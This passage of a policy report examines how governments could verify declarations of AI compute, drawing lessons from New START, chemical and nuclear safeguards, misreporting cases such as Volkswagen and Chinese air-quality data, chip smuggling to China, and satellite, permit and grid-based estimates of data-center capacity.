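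Governments could adopt similar rules for compute and count every chip at its rated FP16 speed, whether it is busy, idle or not yet installed. The 50,000 H100s in the invented run would then count as 49 EFLOPS. That is two and a half times their useful speed during training, but governments would not have to argue about utilization.

### Declarations, notifications and inspections

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. They had seven years to comply, until February 2018, and both did so. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *START Counting* reports the first exchange, and Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START* has later Russian figures:

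| Declared | Deployed warheads | Deployed missiles and bombers | All launchers and bombers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, February 2011 | 1,800 | 882 | 1,124 |
| Russia, February 2011 | 1,537 | 521 | 865 |
| Russia, March 2022 | 1,474 | 526 | 761 |
| Limit from 2018 | 1,550 | 700 | 800 |

Under New START, the United States and Russia each declared their totals and the number of warheads at each missile and submarine base twice a year. In between, each notified the other whenever a missile or launcher changed location or status. Every missile carried a unique identifier, and Russia gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fueled missile left its factory at Votkinsk, so American satellites could watch for it. By early 2020, the two countries had exchanged 19,852 notifications, about six a day, and carried out 328 inspections, about as many as the treaty allowed, according to the Federation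 of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* (2020).

Under New START, each side could make 18 inspections a year. Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* says the previous treaty, START I, had allowed 28, but each New START inspection gathered more information. In ten of the 18, the host first declared how many warheads were on every deployed missile at the base. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them.

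One missile per visit is a small sample. If a tenth of Russia's missiles had carried more warheads than it declared, and the inspectors picked at random, ten inspections would have had a 65% chance of finding at least one. If one in a hundred had, the chance would have been about 10%. The inspections were therefore a deterrent to large-scale cheating. A cheat also had to falsify the base total and the later notifications consistently, which is harder than falsifying one number.

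### How the exchange ended

New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, Russia suspended the treaty and stopped sending data, and the United States withheld its data and notifications in response. Russia's conditions for returning were that the United States end its support for Ukraine and bring France and Britain into arms control talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. Neither condition concerned a dispute over the count. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) interprets the suspension as an attempt to use the treaty as leverage, since Russia did not withdraw and said it would keep to the limits.

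Russia's last declaration under New START, for September 2022, was 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. The U.S. Department of State's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expressed high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale in 2024. But it could not certify compliance, because Russia was probably close to the warhead limit and may have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year. Satellites and spies could still rule out a large violation without Russia's help, but the declarations and inspections had supplied the detail needed to rule out a small one.

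The same would probably be true of data centers. An outsider can notice a large new campus, but would need a declaration to know whether it holds 80,000 chips or 100,000.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe the treaty's limits for another year, but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States never formally replied. President Trump said he wanted a better treaty, and American officials want it to cover all of Russia's nuclear weapons and address China's growing arsenal. Russia's foreign minister said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Negotiators reportedly discussed an informal six-month understanding, but a State Department official denied there was any "gentlemen's agreement", according to the Antiwar.com story *State Department Official*.

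Nothing binding has replaced the treaty. Talks on a successor had not begun by late September (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). On 19 November, the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable for it (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026), and the Arms Control Association found no steps toward limits in their statement (*China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026).

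China has never taken part in exchanges like New START's. In February, its disarmament ambassador repeated that the United States and Russia must cut their much larger arsenals first. In Shenzhen, Xi Jinping did not repeat that condition, which may be a small opening. A country with fewer weapons has reason to avoid a detailed count, because uncertainty makes it look stronger and its few sites harder to target. China could see chip counts the same way while it has fewer advanced chips than the United States.

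### Declaring chemicals and plutonium

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers private industry. Members declare any weapons they have and the civilian plants that make or use certain chemicals above set amounts. For some widely traded chemicals, a plant that makes at least 30 tonnes a year reports only a range, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes or 1,000 to 10,000. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can then visit the plant, while competitors learn little about its business.

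Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory. The host must let inspectors in, but "managed access" rules let it protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It can clear papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and limit laboratory tests to showing whether a listed chemical is present. It can also restrict inspectors to rooms they choose at random. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so these rules have been tested only in practice runs.

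The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks civilian nuclear material with bookkeeping. For each plant and period, inspectors calculate:

Unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

When inspectors compare the plutonium a plant should hold with the amount they measure, the difference is rarely zero, because plutonium sticks to pipes and every weighing has an error. At one Japanese fuel plant, about 70 kilograms had built up inside the equipment by 1994, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb. Chips would be easier to account for because they can be counted. If a company starts the year with 50,000 chips, buys 20,000 and retires 3,000, an inspector should find 67,000. A count of 65,500 would leave 1,500 unaccounted for.

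Figures that add up show only that a declaration is consistent. North Korea's first declaration to the IAEA, in 1992, listed about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated from reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the laboratory with cloths and analyzed the dust. Separating plutonium removes the americium in it, and one form of plutonium then decays into new americium at a known rate, so the amount that has built up gives the date of separation. The dust contained plutonium of several ages, so North Korea had separated plutonium more than once. The IAEA asked to visit two sites where it suspected hidden waste. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

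The IAEA caught North Korea's false declaration by finding a physical trace that the country hadn't thought to fake. But the agency couldn't tell whether North Korea was hiding grams or kilograms of plutonium, and it couldn't force the country to give inspectors access.

The gaps in Syria's declaration emerged more slowly. When Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, it declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. All of them were destroyed, mostly by other countries. That was a real achievement, but OPCW inspectors kept finding traces that didn't match the declaration, and Syria kept amending it. In 2017, a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, and international investigators held the Syrian government responsible. After that government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 further sites might have been part of the program.

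The IAEA distinguishes between a declaration's correctness and its completeness. It became more concerned about completeness after Iraq ran a secret weapons program alongside the facilities the agency inspected. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction for compute. Inspectors would have to verify a country's account of what its declared chips did, and also that it has no hidden data centers and no undeclared work running in known ones.

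### Where the comparison breaks down

Several scholars think nuclear history is a poor guide to AI. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a London think tank, argued in 2023 that the nuclear governance model would not work for AI. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, who favored talks between Washington and Beijing, pointed out the same year that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies are leading the development of AI. A government can order its rocket forces to open a silo for inspection, but a cloud company may contest demands for data to protect its customers and trade secrets.

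The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence that arms-control reporting can extend to private firms, because its members passed laws requiring firms to declare certain chemicals and admit inspectors. It also covers chemicals with ordinary uses, such as thiodiglycol, which is used to make both ballpoint ink and mustard gas. A chemist can test whether a tank contains thiodiglycol, but a chip does the same multiplications for a weather forecast, a chatbot or a weapons program, so counting chips doesn't show what they are used for.

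A missile is also a discrete object that stays in one place for years, while computation is an activity. The treaties offer some help here because they limited launchers, not the number of missiles a country might fire. The equivalent for AI would be to declare chips and sites as the fixed stock and treat training runs separately. Scher and Thiergart (2024) take this approach in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, proposing that inspectors count the chips in data centers. The approach is weaker for AI because chips are easier to hide than launchers. Someone could spread 5,000 chips over a dozen ordinary buildings, and Scher and Thiergart expect a determined state to try something similar.

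A more serious difficulty is that compute figures go out of date much faster than weapons counts. Russia declared 521 deployed missiles and bombers in 2011 and 526 in 2022, so six-month-old figures were still reliable. For compute, a rule requiring notice before a large shipment of chips leaves a factory, like the one for missiles leaving Votkinsk, would be more useful than a twice-yearly census.

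The hardest objection to answer is that compute is only a rough proxy for risk. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, but no FLOP total marks a comparable threshold. Baker and colleagues accept that checking compliance with a technical rule doesn't show whether the rule addresses the danger. Arms control also used crude measures, such as launcher counts that ignored accuracy and explosive power, but both sides broadly agreed on what a missile could do.

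Baker and colleagues still think the history gives some hope that rivals will want to cooperate, citing the Cuban missile crisis as evidence that a severe shared threat can push them into deep and fairly quick cooperation. That seems right, but the New START record suggests a limit. The United States and Russia shared the threat of nuclear war throughout, and their data exchange still collapsed over Ukraine.

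## Who would misreport, and how it would show

Some filers could overstate their AI compute and energy use, and others could understate it. Investigators in other fields have dealt with false reports for decades and have developed tests that work even when nobody can inspect the site.

### Who gains from which error

| Who reports | Figure | Tempting error | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer just above a legal threshold | Training compute | Too low | Avoids safety duties |
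| Data center operator | Energy use, PUE | Too low | Licences, cheaper power, a better label |
| Company requesting a grid connection | Future peak load | Too high | Reserves capacity |
| Local government | Computing capacity | Too high | Subsidies, promotion |
| State seeking prestige or deterrence | National capacity | Too high | Looks stronger |
| State facing export controls | Foreign chips held | Too low | Protects its supply |
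| Chip reseller | Buyer and destination | False | Gets around export controls |

A low figure can also make a developer look efficient, as DeepSeek-V3's $6 million did.

China might want to overstate its total computing capacity while understating its Nvidia chips. To do both, it would have to overstate the chips it makes at home, which outsiders have estimated. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's, measured in computing power. A declaration broken down by chip type would therefore be harder to falsify this way than a single total.

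### When cheating pays

In the simplest model of inspection, cheating pays when

Gain > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual turnover has trained a model just over a threshold, and staying outside the rules would save it $5 million in testing, paperwork and delay. Suppose also that it would have a 25% chance of getting caught. That is the median detection rate that Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) assumes for chip smuggling, based partly on estimates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%).

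| Rule | Maximum penalty | Expected penalty at 25% | Detection rate that would deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $60 million | $15 million | Above 8% |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | $0.75 million | None |
| California, one violation | $1 million | $0.25 million | None |

Under the EU's rules, the developer would do better to report honestly. Under either state law, it would gain by misreporting even if it was certain to be caught, unless the state could charge it with several violations. The model probably overstates the temptation to misreport because it leaves out damage to reputation and employees who might talk. But it also assumes maximum fines, which understates the temptation.

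Repeated reporting makes misreporting more likely to be detected. If each false quarterly filing had a 5% chance of exposure, the chance of being caught at least once over three years would be 46%.

In the model, a regulator who finds a false figure can prove it, but a wide error margin makes that harder. The European Commission accepts estimates within 30%, so a developer whose run took 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP could declare just under 10^25 and stay within the margin. Deliberately choosing the low end would be dishonest, but an inspector would have to prove intent.

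The inspector's estimate also has a margin of error. If that is 30% too, the margins multiply, and a developer could use up to 1.69 × 10^25 FLOP before anyone could show that its declaration was outside the permitted range. For runs between 1.0 and 1.69 × 10^25 FLOP, the chance of a penalty is close to zero, so no fine is large enough to deter misreporting. With margins of 10% on both sides, the upper limit falls to 1.21 × 10^25 FLOP. At fivefold growth a year, the wider band equals about four months of growth and the narrower one about six weeks.

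### Misreporting by accounting choice

A developer near a threshold doesn't need to invent a number. It can choose favorable assumptions, which Casper and colleagues call "creative compliance". In the invented training run, the choices would have these effects:

| Choice | Effect on the invented run |
|---|---|
| Narrow scope | 8.2 × 10^25 FLOP by the narrowest definition, 16.7 × 10^25 by the broadest |
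| Relabeled activity | 1.0 × 10^25 disappears if reinforcement learning counts as research |
| Work split among firms or countries | Each regulator sees only part of the run |
| Convenient utilization | Pre-training falls from 7.2 to 5.4 × 10^25 if the developer assumes 30% instead of 40% |

A government that wants to look strong has an incentive to report high utilization. Each of these choices can also be made honestly, which makes them hard to punish.

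Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators could treat all the legal entities that formally collaborate on a model as one developer. This would cover work split by contract but not looser arrangements. They also suggest separate thresholds for cost and compute. Machine-written text takes a lot of compute and little money, while human-written text costs a lot and uses almost no compute, so a developer that switches between them to lower one figure tends to raise the other. Spending also leaves invoices, so a developer that buys answers from another company's model knows what it paid, though it may not know how much compute they took.

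### Readings that stop just short of a limit

Chinese cities' air-quality reports are the best-studied case of figures distorted by a threshold. During the 2000s, cities reported their own readings, and the government counted a day as a "blue-sky day" if a city's pollution index was 100 or lower. The count affected officials' careers. From 2006 to 2010, a city earned full marks for air quality if more than 85% of its days qualified.

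Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, obtained ten years of daily readings for 113 cities, including confidential data on each pollutant. Their test, called a bunching or discontinuity test, relies on the fact that no city controls its air precisely. In honest data, days slightly over the limit should be about as common as days slightly under it. They calculated

θ = ln(frequency just above the limit) − ln(frequency just below it)

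A city that reports honestly should have a θ near zero. If days just above the limit are half as common as days just below, θ is −0.69. For coarse particles, the pollutant that usually decided whether a day qualified, 61 cities (55%) had a significant drop at the limit, compared with about five or six expected by chance. Sulfur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide, which rarely decided whether a day qualified, had no such drop.

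Some cities misreported blatantly. Time's *More Sketchy Pollution Numbers* reports that in 2007 Chengdu had 52 days just under the limit and none just over. The incentive also seems to have mattered. *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?*, which covers 37 large cities, found that the jump at 100 grew after 2003, when a city needed at least 80% blue-sky days to qualify for a national award.

The manipulation was smaller in scale than the number of flagged cities might suggest. *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) estimates that Beijing manipulated between 4% and 16.8% of its reported blue-sky days each year.

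Some of this may have been another accounting choice. Ghanem and Zhang point out that a city needed only 12 hours of valid readings to report a daily average for particles, so it could discard hours with high readings by calling them equipment faults. There was also sabotage, and Caixin Global (2017) reports that local officials were arrested for tampering with monitors.

The test would miss a city that subtracted the same amount from every reading, because this would shift all its figures without creating a jump. Detecting it takes an independent sensor. RT Magazine describes a study of five Chinese cities from 2015 to 2017 that compared official readings with those from monitors at US diplomatic posts. It found that four had under-reported, particularly on days with high pollution.

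A bunching test would be weaker for AI models because only a few a year fall near any compute threshold, whereas Ghanem and Zhang had up to 3,650 readings per city. If five developers declared totals close to 10^25 FLOP, and honest totals were equally likely to fall on either side, all five would fall just below it by chance 1 time in 32. That result would suggest misreporting but not prove it.

Developers can also control the size of a training run much better than a city can control its air. A developer may legally stop at 0.95 × 10^25 operations to avoid the rules, so a regulator could use a cluster of reported figures just below the threshold to choose which accounts to audit, but not as proof that anyone had lied. To see such a cluster, the regulator would need figures from developers below the threshold, which the California and New York laws don't collect.

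### Comparing a report with an independent measurement

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed every official emissions test. American regulators ran those tests in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a fixed driving pattern. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads.

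Two of the three cars were below the nitrogen oxide limit in the laboratory, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car met the standard on the road except on hilly routes. Thompson and colleagues warned against generalizing from three cars, but the difference between the road and laboratory results was far too large to be explained by measurement error.

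Volkswagen installed software that detected official tests and turned on the full emissions controls only during them. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 such vehicles in the United States, in model years 2009 to 2016, and some emitted up to 40 times the limit. The cars were on sale for years before anyone noticed. Volkswagen agreed to a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements, or about $7,300 per car, in addition to separate multi-billion-dollar settlements.

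The laboratory test failed because Volkswagen knew the conditions in advance. A utilization figure from a demonstration run would have the same weakness, since the developer would choose the conditions. Records from ordinary operation are better evidence.

China's fisheries statistics overstated its sea catch. The reported catch grew rapidly from the mid-1980s to the late 1990s, while the country's coastal waters showed signs of overfishing. Watson, Pang and Pauly (2001), in *The Marine Fisheries of China*, attributed the reported growth mainly to local officials, whose careers depended on rising output.

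There was no second count of the fish, so Watson and colleagues predicted what the catch should have been. They divided the sea into half-degree cells and fitted a statistical model to predict each cell's catch from its depth and plant growth, which feeds the fish. The model worked reasonably well for most of the world but not for Chinese waters, where reported catches exceeded predictions by as much as 10 tonnes per square kilometer a year. By the official figures, the Chinese coast was almost as productive as Peru's, one of the world's richest fishing grounds.

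Because China's catch was so large, the false figures made the world total seem stable when it had probably been falling for over a decade. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which compiles the statistics, was less worried. In Science News' *Fishy data hid decline in global catch*, the head of the organization's fisheries data unit said the "alleged discrepancies" mainly affected China's coastal fisheries.

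In 1998 Beijing tried to discourage inflated reports of fish catches with a "zero growth" policy. The policy removed the reward for exaggerating, but it gave officials a reason to report exactly zero growth whatever the actual catch.

China also underreported its overseas catch. SeafoodSource reports that China declared an average of 368,000 tons a year from 2000 to 2011, which fisheries scientists considered much too small. Officials at home had production targets to meet, while fleets off West Africa had reasons to report less than they caught. Applying one correction factor to everything a country reports would therefore be a mistake.

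The fisheries method would work for national computing totals. An analyst could predict a country's capacity from chip production, imports and electricity use, then look for provinces or years where the official figure is far higher than predicted.

### Hidden, rented and missing chips

In AI, the best evidence of concealment concerns chips that US export rules bar from China. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had moved chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s into the country, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI compute.

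Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It added up the chips reported in indictments and news investigations, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It also estimated sales in China's gray market by multiplying the number of sellers by their likely volumes. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000. Their similarity is encouraging, but both methods depend on guesses about unobserved activity, and assuming a detection rate of 10% rather than 80% would give a very different total.

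One of the largest discrepancies involved Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 doesn't show where the chips went, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

Trade statistics offer another consistency test because two countries record the same shipment. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods that pass through a third port. But a sixfold difference is large, and it is consistent with the incentives to misreport. An exporter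 in Malaysia has a reason to hide a banned shipment, while an importer in China has little reason to, because selling the chips is legal there.

Customs seizures have also turned up false paperwork. In June 2026, Malaysian officers seized 72 servers that the shipper had declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that in October officers intercepted another $12.2 million of servers, labeled as electric components. Each seizure was worth less than 1% of the gap that Juniewicz found. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) announces charges, not yet proven, in a larger case involving more than $300 million of servers.

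Chips outside China can do work for Chinese companies without smuggling. Fortune (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives of training data, planning to build models in data centers there and take them home. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation of Chinese-owned companies in the United States, some of which had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. Renting computing power abroad was generally legal until November 2026, when a US rule began requiring licences for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*).

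Offshore computing makes national totals ambiguous. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts the chips in China plus those that China can rent, so a rented cluster in Malaysia would belong in China's total, though Malaysia could reasonably count it too. Offshore computing also complicates investigations. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found traces of restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese models, but such traces can't show whether the chips were in China or Malaysia.

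China's official capacity figures don't show whether they include smuggled chips. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 1.3 million without the smuggled ones. The industry ministry's total for March 2026 equals about 1.9 million H100s at FP16, but its closeness to the higher estimate doesn't prove that smuggled chips were counted. Official capacity was growing by about 140 EFLOPS a month that spring and summer, so three months of growth would cover most of the gap between 1.3 million and 1.9 million.

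Other figures are unavailable. The Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch AI's data on AI supercomputers, treats the Chinese totals as a minimum because little information is public. The dataset covers an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's capacity.

### Whether self-reports are worth having without inspection

Wang and colleagues consider self-reported energy data inadequate for regulation without independent verification. Misreporting in other fields gives this view some support. Volkswagen sold cars with false test results for years, and inflated reports of fish catches misled the world for about a decade.

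But outsiders caught both Volkswagen and the Chinese cities because they had filed reports that could be checked. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains that carmakers must certify to the EPA that their vehicles meet the emissions standards. When the road tests disagreed, the government could hold Volkswagen to a specific written claim. Ghanem and Zhang found the evidence against the Chinese cities in the cities' own reports.

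Chip sales also leave shipping records that give investigators a place to start. On 30 November 2026, the server maker Gigabyte said that a server found in Shanghai with banned Nvidia chips had originally gone to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai* (2026). C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records and trade and company data to identify routes by which restricted chips probably reached Chinese users. According to Epoch AI, catching a repeat offender tends to expose earlier shipments too.

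Liability works best against companies that have something to lose in the country where they report. It does little against a smuggler who uses a shell company, and no court can fine a government for a false chip count. A government that misreports instead faces the reaction of its rivals, which may be mild if those rivals also want the agreement to survive.

A government's self-report is useful to other governments roughly in proportion to the detail it contains, because details can be checked. A national total of 1,882 EFLOPS is almost impossible to disprove if the report doesn't state the numerical precision, break the total down by site or list the chips. But a customs record, an electricity bill or a former employee can show that a declaration of 50,000 H100s at a named address is false.

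## Checking a declaration from outside: chips, buildings and electricity

Suppose a government declares that a data center at a named address holds 50,000 H100s, the chips used in the invented training run. A rival that can't enter the building can still photograph it, read any public permits, and assess whether the country could have obtained that many chips. This kind of evidence works well for finding large sites and estimating the most computing capacity a country could plausibly have, but it shows little about what the chips did.

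### From cooling fans to chips

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a large data center needs a lot of cooling equipment, most of it outdoors. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, this is a key reason outsiders can find big sites.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts tell an AI data center from a warehouse or factory in a satellite image. They look for cooling units with fans, a row of backup generators, and a substation, which connects the site to the grid. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites show when builders clear the land and add roofs. To count the fans, analysts need commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 cm or less.

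The analysts then estimate how much heat each unit can remove, from its type, size and number of fans, using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the most power the computing equipment can draw. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. One Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each. The method gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW for this building, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document.

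A second formula converts power into chips:

Number of chips = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Multiplying a chip's rated power by the server overhead gives its share of the server's rated power, which is 1.275 kW for an H100. Epoch AI uses an IT overhead of 1.14 to account for computing equipment outside the AI servers, which brings the IT power needed to about 1.45 kW per H100, or 73 MW for the declared 50,000. Epoch AI estimated that 121 chillers at Colossus 2, SpaceX's AI data center in Memphis, Tennessee, could support 200 MW. At that ratio, the declared site would need about 44 similar chillers.

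About 80% of Epoch AI's power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the declared site, that gives a range of 52 to 102 MW, or 36,000 to 70,000 H100s. An analyst could reject a declaration of 20,000 or 150,000 chips, but not one of 40,000.

Where Epoch AI had another estimate to compare, the cooling method gave 77% to 118% of the reference value. But Epoch AI had tuned the method on the same reference data, so the factor of 1.4 is the safer estimate of the error. The specifications themselves would allow errors of a factor of two.

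Analysts can also misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin and calculated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for the building's size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of its Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips get hotter.

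Outsiders may also struggle to repeat an estimate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's public method doesn't explain in detail how to analyze the images, and that the consultancy SemiAnalysis sells its model instead of publishing it. Two governments could calibrate a shared method by giving each other the true capacity of a few sites, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear tests.

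A government that wanted to overstate its computing capacity could build a data center with cooling but no computing equipment. In Epoch AI's cost model, land and buildings cost $12 billion per gigawatt and computing equipment costs $26 billion. A 73 MW decoy would therefore cost about $0.9 billion, a third as much as an equipped data center of the same size.

### Two sites, measured from outside

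Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) shows how the evidence fits together. SpaceX had described the site in its S-1 filing, the document that a company gives US regulators before it sells shares to the public. The filing listed about 440,000 Nvidia processors in three batches, with about 830 MW of server power. Epoch AI compared this with what it could see in June 2026:

| Evidence | IT power |
|---|---|
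| Company filing (830 MW × 1.14) | 946 MW |
| Gas turbines | About 900 MW |
| Cooling equipment | About 850 MW |

The three figures are within about 10% of each other, and Epoch AI adopted the highest. The estimate came from the company's own numbers, and the images then confirmed it. A government would check a declaration in the same order.

Colossus 2 was the largest AI data center operating in September 2026, at 946 MW. By 6 November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed it second, behind a 1,037 MW site in New Carlisle that Amazon runs for Anthropic. Epoch AI now puts Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW, ahead of the New Carlisle site again.

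China's sites are harder to estimate because outsiders rarely have a filing like SpaceX's. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a campus in Inner Mongolia built by Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded one zone because it had so few cooling towers that its buildings probably don't hold powerful AI chips. The cooling on the four remaining buildings could support 286 MW.

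Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) then worked out how much of the estimated 286 MW was in use. Some satellite images showed water vapor over the cooling towers. Others showed colored "ghosts" around the fans, which appear because the blades move between the moments when the satellite records each color. Parked cars were another sign of operation. One building showed none of these signs and had only recently passed a completion check. The report also allowed for empty racks, since operators reportedly fill about 76% of the racks in the area. Together, these adjustments cut the estimate to 170 MW.

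Cottier and Bye then inferred which chips the site used from what Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has about 0.76 times the computing power of an H100, so they put the site's total at about 81,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

The central estimate for Horinger is about 7% of the 1.11 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI had estimated for Colossus 2. Given the uncertainty about Horinger alone, the share could be anywhere from 3% to 13%. With Epoch AI's newer figure of 1.475 million for Colossus 2, the central share is 5.5%. Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centers, so all of these figures support the conclusion that China's biggest sites are much smaller than America's.

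Horinger has 18% of the power of Colossus 2 but only 7% of its computing capacity, because Nvidia's newer chips do far more work per watt. An image doesn't show which chips are inside. The same 73 MW of computing equipment could hold very different capacities:

| Chips inside | H100-equivalents per MW | H100-equivalents in 73 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend, as at Horinger | 476 | 35,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 688 | 50,000 |
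| Nvidia B200 and B300, as at Colossus 2 | 1,175 | 86,000 |

Cottier and Bye's assumption about the chips is reasonable, since Huawei owns the site and makes its own chips. The assumption would be much less reliable for a Chinese cloud company that might have bought smuggled Nvidia chips.

Their estimate also allows a rough check on China's national total. At FP16, 81,000 H100s perform about 80 EFLOPS, or 3% of the 2,450 EFLOPS that China reported for July 2026. Reaching that total would take about thirty sites like Horinger, but Cottier and Bye found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger's capacity. Smaller sites and older machines could make up the rest. The official total may also include chips that companies have bought but not installed.

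### Permits and power connections

Permits can show a site's capacity before the building is finished. Data centers usually have diesel generators for power cuts, and in the United States these normally need an air quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the power of each. Suppose the permit for the declared site lists 35 generators of 2.5 MW, or 87.5 MW in total. If they can power the whole site and its peak PUE is 1.2, the computing equipment can draw 73 MW. With a peak PUE of 1.4, which Epoch AI assumes for companies other than the largest cloud providers, it can draw 62.5 MW, enough for 43,000 H100s.

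This fails if the generators cover only part of the load, which is increasingly common at the largest AI data centers. Plans can also change after the permits are public, as when Microsoft paused construction of the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025. Epoch AI had six estimates of total power for each building at Stargate Abilene, OpenAI's site in Texas. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

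A grid connection gives an upper limit on how much power a site can take from the grid. The limit can be loose, since new data centers in Texas reached only about half the load they had requested. A site may also get most of its power from other sources. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* reports about 1,300 MW of generating capacity for Colossus 2, mainly gas turbines and batteries, while the 300 MW of grid power goes only to the older Colossus 1. An analyst with only the grid records would have greatly underestimated one of the largest AI data centers in the world. The turbines, just across the state line in Mississippi, are easy to see from above.

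Permits and similar local documents are more useful for checking the more open country. Many American local governments post permits online, while practice elsewhere varies widely. For Horinger, the only comparable document was a local government announcement in September 2026 that one building had passed its completion check. A government that came to regard data centers as military secrets could stop publishing such notices, but satellite images don't depend on its cooperation.

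### Recognizing a data center from its meter

A grid company can see a customer's electricity use without knowing what the building is for. Wang and colleagues propose training software to identify data centers by their high, steady load day and night, since electricity use in offices and shops varies with occupancy. They write that the software can distinguish data centers from other buildings with an accuracy above 85% to 90%.

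Wang and colleagues cite two studies for this figure, but neither compared a data center with any other building, so the accuracy of their proposal is unknown. In *Power Data Classification*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2016) recorded the power use of servers running 13 kinds of program and trained software to recognize the program. The software was right 84% of the time with a standard method and up to 93% with their own. In *Machine Learning Based Framework for Estimation of Data Center Power*, Karimi and Arab (2020) recorded the sound of a server's fans and used it to sort the server's power use into four levels. They were right 85% of the time with air-conditioning noise in the background.

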